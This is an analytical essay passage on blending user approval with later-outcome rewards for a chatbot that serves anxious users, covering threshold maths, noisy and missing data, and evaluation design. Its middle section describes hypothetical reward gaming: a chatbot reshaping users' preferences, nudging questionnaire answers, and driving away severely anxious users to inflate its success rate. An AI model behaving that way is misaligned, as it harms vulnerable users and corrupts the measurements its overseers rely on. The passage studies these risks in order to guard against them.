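Suppose the company now has a predicted outcome for each reply to a repeated question, and combines it with the predicted thumbs. In this invented example, reassurance scores 0.80 on approval and −0.30 on outcome, while support scores 0.65 and 0.20. If the outcome has weight w and approval has weight 1 − w, the totals are

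reassurance: 0.80 × (1 − w) − 0.30 × w = 0.80 − 1.10w
support: 0.65 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w = 0.65 − 0.45w.

Support earns a higher reward once 0.65w exceeds 0.15, or when w is above about 0.23. In general, the threshold is the gap in approval divided by the sum of the two gaps, here 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50). The threshold depends on the units, so a company that doubles the length of the outcome scale will need a smaller w for the same result.

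A threshold of 0.23 looks easy to meet, but real data would probably push it up.

| Situation | Measured gap in outcome | Support wins when w exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original example | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| A noisy predictor recovers 40% of the gap | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Half the users who got worse after reassurance don't answer | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 40% of users answer, and the rest count on approval alone | 0.50 among those who answer | 0.58 |
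| The true gap is a tenth as large | 0.05 | 0.75 |

When outcomes are noisy, a model trained to predict them makes predictions close to the average for everyone, which shrinks the predicted difference in outcomes between responses. Approval is easy to predict, so the predicted difference in approval remains.

Noise also makes the threshold uncertain. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and the company has 100 follow-ups for each kind of reply, its estimate of the outcome gap could plausibly fall between 0.22 and 0.78, which would put the threshold between 0.16 and 0.40. With 20 follow-ups each, the company might not be able to tell which reply is better.

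In the example with missing answers, each user is either better (+1) or worse (−1). An average of −0.30 after reassurance means that 35 percent got better and 65 percent got worse. If half of those who got worse never answer, the average among those who do answer is +0.04, and reassurance seems to do no harm. Missing answers can also make the supportive policy look better than it is, as they did when it drove away people it had failed to help.

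Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, treat unseen outcomes as missing data and use plentiful short-term measurements, called surrogates, to estimate effects more precisely from the few outcomes researchers observe. Their method doesn't require the surrogates to capture the whole effect, an assumption they say almost always fails in practice. But it can't help much if people stop answering for reasons that don't show up in the company's records.

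Setting w very high would be a poor solution, though an easy one, because most of what the model learned from the outcome would then be noise. It would also give too little weight to approval, which carries useful information about most requests, since people are usually right to dislike a wrong or confusing answer.

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives a formula for the best way to combine two measures in Netflix product experiments: the outcome that matters, which is hard to measure precisely, and a proxy, which is easy to measure precisely. The smaller the experiment, the more weight the proxy should get. With the settings from Chou's simulations, the proxy gets about 93 percent of the weight when there are 1,000 people per group and about 11 percent when there are 20,000.

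Applied carelessly to anxious users, this advice would do harm. It would shift weight to approval when outcome data are poor, although the table shows that the outcome should get more weight when its data are noisy. The two differ because Chou assumes the proxy moves in the same direction as the outcome. The procedure drops any proxy that ends up with a negative weight, which might include approval of replies to repeated questions. Keeping the negative weight would be a mistake, because it would reward the chatbot for annoying people. The company might therefore ignore approval when choosing between reassurance and support for repeated questions, and use it for everything else, including first questions. Anderson and colleagues similarly want the weights to depend on the context and the role the user has chosen for the chatbot.

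### How a model could score well without helping

Rewarding an AI for later outcomes prevents some ways of gaming the reward but creates others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI can change the preferences people use to judge it. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Training for her future satisfaction teaches the assistant that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up content with her diet, so a follow-up questionnaire about satisfaction or regret would record a success.

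A longer horizon doesn't reliably prevent this. In another example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy content, because he hates it, and gains 100 points each time after that, because he has come to like it. The total is negative after one step, zero after two, and positive from the third step on. Clickbait follows the opposite pattern, gaining points at first and losing them over time as people stop trusting the recommendations. Waiting eight weeks to measure the reward could therefore expose the harm of reassurance, but it could also give a chatbot time to change what the user wants.

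Regret is especially vulnerable because it counts only the user's opinion at the end, and someone who has come to depend on ten answers a day may regret nothing. Judging by what the user wanted at the start has the opposite flaw. If a user began by demanding constant reassurance, this standard would never accept a later change of mind as legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards and found that each either left room for unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. A company can at least record users' goals at the start, ask about regret at the end and measure anxiety at both times. If the three disagree, someone should read the conversations before the company trains on the result.

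A chatbot could also change how users report their feelings without changing the feelings. Training reinforces whatever tends to come before a good score, which might include a remark such as "look how far you've come" on the day of the questionnaire. This could happen without any plan to deceive. The company can send the questionnaire at unpredictable times, send it outside the chatbot, and withhold the dates from the model. Answers about last week's sleep or how often someone checked a mole are probably harder to sway than answers about how they feel in general.

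Another risk is that the chatbot drives away the people it is least likely to help. No experiment seems to have shown this with anxious users, but a hypothetical example shows how it would raise the success rate. Suppose 80 of 100 users have mild anxiety, and 70 percent of them improve. The other 20 have severe anxiety, and 20 percent of them improve. The overall success rate is 60 percent. If the chatbot becomes curt with the users who have severe anxiety and they leave, the rate among those who remain is 70 percent, although nobody is better off.

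Whether training encourages this depends on how the reward treats a missing answer. If a missing answer counts as 0 and getting worse counts as −1, the model scores higher when a user who is about to get worse leaves. Excluding missing answers from training removes that direct reward, but a company that compares versions of its model by average outcome will still prefer the one that lost its most anxious users. Counting everyone who leaves as a failure removes the incentive to lose users, but it also counts people who recovered and no longer needed the chatbot as failures. As in the trial, it's better to follow up a random sample of those who left.

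### Checking the trained model

A rising reward during training is weak evidence that users' outcomes are improving, because the predictor learned from conversations with the old model, and training has pushed the new model toward replies that the predictor scores highly. The experts at the workshop agreed that early measures can't replace long experiments, and that a company can't validate a surrogate without running at least a few. So the company needs to randomly assign new users to either the model trained with the outcome reward or an otherwise identical model trained without it, and compare their outcomes after the full eight weeks.

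The main outcome should include a measure the reward didn't use. If training relied on a health anxiety questionnaire, clinical interviews with a sample of users would show whether they are less anxious or have only learned to answer differently. The company should also compare how many people dropped out of each group, separately for those who began with mild and with severe anxiety. It should compare how often people in each group asked someone else for reassurance. Answers to first questions should be compared separately, because a model that has learned to withhold reassurance on the tenth request may have started withholding it on the first.

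If the predicted improvement was 0.4 points and users improved by 0.1, the company can correct the predictor and train the chatbot again. But each round of training can change how early signs relate to later outcomes, so a predictor that was accurate for one model may be wrong for the next. Sigerson and colleagues list treatments that change during a long experiment among the unsolved problems of their field. A company that replaces its chatbot model every two months would get the results of an eight-week experiment just as it was retiring the model it had tested.
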